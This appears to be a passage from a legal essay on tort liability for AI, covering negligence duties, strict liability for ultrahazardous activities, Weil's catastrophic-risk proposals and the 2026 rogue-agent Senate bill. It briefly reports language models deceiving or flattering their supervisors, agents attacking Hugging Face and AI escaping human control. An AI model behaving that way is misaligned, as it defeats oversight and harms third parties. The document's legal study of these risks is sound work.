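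The objection hardly affects the expert systems Cole discussed, since an investigator can follow the aspirin program's reasoning rule by rule. For newer systems, one reply is that courts already relax the rules of proof when a victim cannot identify the cause. Karnow cites *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. California's highest court made each hunter responsible unless he could prove he had not caused the injury. But both hunters were careless, whereas each program's developer might have taken every reasonable precaution.

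A better reply is to focus on the decision to use the system. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) considers it a fallacy to treat AI systems as independent agents with no principals (the people or companies they act for), and argues that existing tort rules are flexible enough for AI. Colorado Lawyer similarly argues that harm becomes more foreseeable as an organisation relies more on a system, and that the organisation remains responsible for the predictable results of handing over decisions. The claimant then has to show that the company should have expected this kind of harm, which is easier than explaining exactly how the programs produced it.

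This reply does not cover harm that no reasonable company would have anticipated. The victim would get no compensation, as Karnow feared, but negligence law has always left some accident victims without it when nobody was at fault.

### AI agents and medical chatbots

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply the hospital analogy to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The agents they discuss run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company could be liable for negligent selection if it chooses an unsuitable agent, and for negligent supervision if it fails to monitor the agent. If the agent delegates work to other agents, Gabison and Xian think a claim over that choice is more likely to concern supervision than selection.

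They also suggest that agents become more like services as their autonomy increases, which supports Cole's preference for negligence. But they note that users may be unable to detect or fix a defect, which is a strong argument for holding providers strictly liable. Supervision is difficult too, because language models sometimes flatter or deceive the people checking their work.

A lawsuit filed in July 2026 raises Cole's questions in a simpler form. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries.

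Unlike Joe, the pastor claims a physical injury, so the restrictions on pure economic loss would not bar his claim. Section 311 of the second Restatement covers physical harm from carelessly supplied false information if the person reasonably relied on it. Causation raises a similar issue to Joe's case, since ChatGPT did not physically prevent the pastor from seeing a doctor. He would need to show that he would have gone sooner without its advice and that earlier treatment would have helped.

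Law reformers disagree about how far the existing rules need to change. The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, with Mark Geistfeld of New York University as reporter, or lead drafter. The project takes the form of "Principles", which can recommend rules to legislatures as well as courts. In Canada, the British Columbia Law Institute's *The Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability Project* recommended legislation on fault, causation and foreseeability, the parts of negligence that Lior considers flexible enough already.

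### Cole's duties and learned models

A language model learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text, so nobody writes most of its knowledge as separate rules. The duty to supply information carefully still makes sense, but a claimant could no longer point to one missing line in a knowledge base, and a court would have to examine how the company trained and tested the model.

Checking a chatbot's input for impossible values catches little, because a chatbot accepts almost any text and, as Gabison and Xian note, its behaviour can change when a user rewords the same request. But a chatbot can ask follow-up questions. If someone asks it whether to give aspirin for a cold, asking the patient's age is still an easy and harmless precaution.

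The duty to disclose unknown flaws is the hardest to apply to language models. The developer of the aspirin program could read all its rules and notice that none mentioned children, but a language model's developer could not find such a gap by reading the billions of numbers inside it. The developer can measure how often the model fails, as researchers did with INTERNIST. A hospital could use that figure to decide whether to buy the system, but a physician could not use it to identify which answers to distrust.

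A general notice that the model "can make mistakes" does little to help a patient decide whether to see a doctor. Since a company cannot describe a flaw it has not found, court disputes will usually be about how hard it should have looked. For a medical chatbot, reasonable testing would at least include common emergencies described in the words frightened patients use.

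## Ultrahazardous activity and strict liability for dangerous AI

Under negligence law, the victim bears the cost of an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented. The rule for ultrahazardous activities moves that cost to the defendant. If a blasting company's explosion throws rock through a neighbour's roof, the company must pay even if its workers did everything correctly.

Strict liability for ultrahazardous activities developed from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The main justification for strict liability is that some activities are dangerous however carefully people carry them out. It also gives companies a reason to consider alternatives. If a company were liable only for carelessness, it could keep blasting near houses as long as it was careful, but if it has to pay for every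 accident, it may find it cheaper to dig.

### The six factors and the shorter test

The first Restatement used the word "ultrahazardous". The second replaced it with "abnormally dangerous" in 1977, and its section 520 lists six factors:

1. the activity creates a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
2. the harm is likely to be great;
3. reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
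4. the activity is not a matter of common usage;
5. the activity is inappropriate to the place;
6. its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The judge, not the jury, weighs these six factors, and an activity need not meet all of them. Section 20 of the third Restatement, in a volume published in 2010, has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

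The common usage requirement is partly about fairness. Most people drive, so they impose similar risks on each other, but a blasting company puts its neighbours at a risk they do not impose on it.

### Cole's suggestion and a tenfold overdose

According to Kingston, Cole suggested this rule only for programs in which a mistaken input could directly threaten life, such as one that administers medicine. The exception is better suited to programs that act on their input than to programs that advise a physician. A year earlier, Mortimer had similarly suggested that a hospital might be strictly liable when computers controlled care without independent human intervention, as in a fully automatic intensive care unit.

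Suppose a nurse mistypes a toddler's weight as 120 kilograms instead of 12. The program allows 0.1 milligrams of morphine per kilogram, so it makes the pump deliver 12 milligrams instead of 1.2, which could stop the child's breathing.

| Factor in section 520 | The dosing program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Depends on how often wrong entries get past the program and the staff | Doubtful |
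| Great harm likely | A tenfold overdose of morphine can kill | Met |
| Care cannot eliminate the risk | Comparing the weight with the child's age would catch this mistake | Probably not met |
| Not in common usage | Automatic dosing is now routine in hospitals, though few people outside them do it | Doubtful |
| Inappropriate place | A hospital is the proper place for it | Not met |
| Dangers outweigh value | The program helps many patients and avoids errors in mental arithmetic | Not met |

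The severity of the harm is the only factor the program clearly meets, and it seems to have been Cole's reason for the exception. The Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, also combined a deadly risk with available precautions. In one Texas accident, the operator typed the code for the wrong beam and quickly corrected it, but the software did not process the correction properly. An earlier model had hardware locks that stopped similar software faults from hurting anyone.

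The child's family would also have trouble finding a defendant. Strict liability applies to whoever carries on the activity, and the developer only sold the program. American courts have generally refused to extend the rule to companies that sell dangerous things, such as handgun makers. The hospital does carry on the activity, but section 24 of the third Restatement excludes people who came into contact with a dangerous activity to benefit from it, as most patients do. The rule mainly protects outsiders, such as the blasting company's neighbours, so Cole's medical example fits it poorly. The family would do better to argue in negligence that the program should have compared the child's weight with their age.

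### Henson and Weil on advanced AI

Two American law professors have made much wider claims than Cole's. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that some uses of AI already qualify as abnormally dangerous. Because AI's creators often cannot explain how it reaches its conclusions, Henson thinks victims would struggle to show which harms a careful company should have foreseen, which strict liability would not require them to do.

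Henson applies the six factors to a widely used tool that selected patients for extra medical care and favoured White patients over Black ones, and concludes that it arguably meets the test. The example is weak on the question of reasonable care, because such care could have substantially reduced the risk. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias in such a tool to its use of past medical spending as a measure of need, and changing what the tool predicted removed most of the bias.

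Henson also proposes dropping the test's factors on common usage and place, and revising the factor on care to consider whether harms remain unforeseeable even when the company takes reasonable care. These changes would make it easier to include AI, but they would also remove the fairness argument that separates blasting from driving. Henson wants strict liability only for injury to people, land or personal property from AI uses that might count as abnormally dangerous.

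Henson recommends covering large losses with insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power. Each nuclear operator must buy its own insurance. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, every licensed operator contributes a share, up to a limit. For the most serious accidents, operators also give up their legal defences, so victims need to prove only that the accident caused their loss. The cap on liability protects the industry but leaves others to bear any loss above it.

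Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. Weil would therefore use punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, in smaller cases to make companies pay for the risk of catastrophe.

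Suppose an AI system causes $20 million of injuries, and the evidence shows that releasing it also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $1 billion. No court could collect $10 trillion after such a catastrophe, but the court hearing the injury case could add punitive damages for the $1 billion risk. If it expected several such cases, it could divide the $1 billion among them.

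This would change the law considerably, because American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example would be 50 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case, and most of the people Weil wants to protect would be outside the case.

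Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. A reply in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the paper, acknowledges this danger and proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the harm is connected to the catastrophic risk. For example, an agent that deceived its supervisors would justify larger punitive damages than a chatbot that gave a wrong dose.

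By February 2026, when Weil spoke at Harvard, the framework consisted of strict liability, insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks (Harvard Law School, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2026). Insurers could then charge more for seemingly dangerous models before any accident happened.

### Objections to the wider claim

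More than a billion people use AI, so it doesn't seem to be an uncommon activity. Developing frontier models, the subject of Weil's comparison, might still count as uncommon because only a few companies do it. However, the official comments on section 20 treat supplying electricity or gas to most buildings as common usage, even though few companies do it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company whose chatbot reaches most households.

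Strict liability could apply to AI even though nearly all uses of it are harmless. Most explosions on building sites are harmless too, but a small chance of enormous harm can still be a highly significant risk. That chance is harder to prove for AI than for dynamite, whose effects courts know, because experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Victims could also recover only for harm from the danger that led a court to call AI ultrahazardous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink into killing their kittens, and the Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because that was not the danger that made blasting ultrahazardous. If a court found advanced AI ultrahazardous because it might escape human control, strict liability would probably not cover bad medical advice.

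Many AI accidents also look preventable. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because the leak seemed to result from carelessness, which negligence law could deal with. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, likewise defends negligence, with qualifications, as the basis of liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI products. The reply is that the test for strict liability concerns the risk that remains after reasonable care. That risk is small for a dosing program, but nobody knows how large it is for the most advanced models. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it makes the legal test harder to satisfy.

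Henson's emphasis on unpredictability creates a further problem because, as *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points out, even strict liability assumes a recognisable danger that the defendant can control. The better answer is that a company need only foresee the general kind of harm, just as a tiger's owner can be strictly liable without knowing whom it will bite or when.

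Strict liability might also discourage useful work. *How Should AI Liability Work* connects the pattern of American innovation with where liability does and does not fall. Mortimer went further for computer networks that match organs with patients, and thought claimants might have to prove gross negligence or recklessness so that development could continue. Weil's reply, in substance, is that a company that does not pay for the risks it creates will take too many of them. This is persuasive about harm to outsiders, but an AI company also creates benefits that nobody pays it for. Charging it for all the harm while it collects only part of the benefit could stop some worthwhile projects.

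The last difficulty is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. A company with $100 billion can pay at most a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such a loss. Compulsory insurance helps up to the amount insurers will cover, and Weil's proposed punitive damages address the rest only if smaller accidents come first. Regulation before release does not depend on a company's ability to pay, which supports the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that tort law should mostly fill gaps until such regulation exists. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) rejects that secondary role.

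Courts could accept the wider claim only by extending the law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers truly strict liability for physical harm from AI possible and perhaps desirable, partly because it could make litigation cheaper, but notes that tort law has mostly not gone in that direction.

### Rogue agents and the Senate proposal

Donald Hawthorne, of the law firm Carter Ledyard, wrote *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* in October 2026, after a series of hacking incidents. In the best known, about 1,000 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hawthorne asked whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties.

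Negligence law can deal with part of this problem. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers should not escape liability just because an agent caused harm by a new or obscure route. A victim who shows that the harm was foreseeable must still show that the company failed to take reasonable care. If the company took every reasonable precaution, only strict liability would help the victim. But the ultrahazardous rule would not cover most hacking, because stolen data and lost business are not physical harm.

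Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's plan covers reckless design and reckless deployment. The Chinese-language report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives more detail:

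- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

Neither standard is strict liability, since the developer's is close to negligence and the operator's requires actual knowledge. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that this act already has a recklessness provision and allows some victims to sue. But that provision requires intentional access to a computer, which is hard to prove when no person told the agent to break in.

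At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, the law professor Paul Ohm went further than the bill by proposing strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI cyber incident, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. If a developer installed reasonable safeguards but its agent still shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the developer would be liable under Ohm's proposal but not under the bill as 葉 describes it.

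Congress had related proposals before it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

The Hawley–Murphy bill faces opposition within Hawley's party. President Trump has urged restraint on regulation, and most Republicans at the hearing emphasised competition with China. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. It remains a proposal and, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends.
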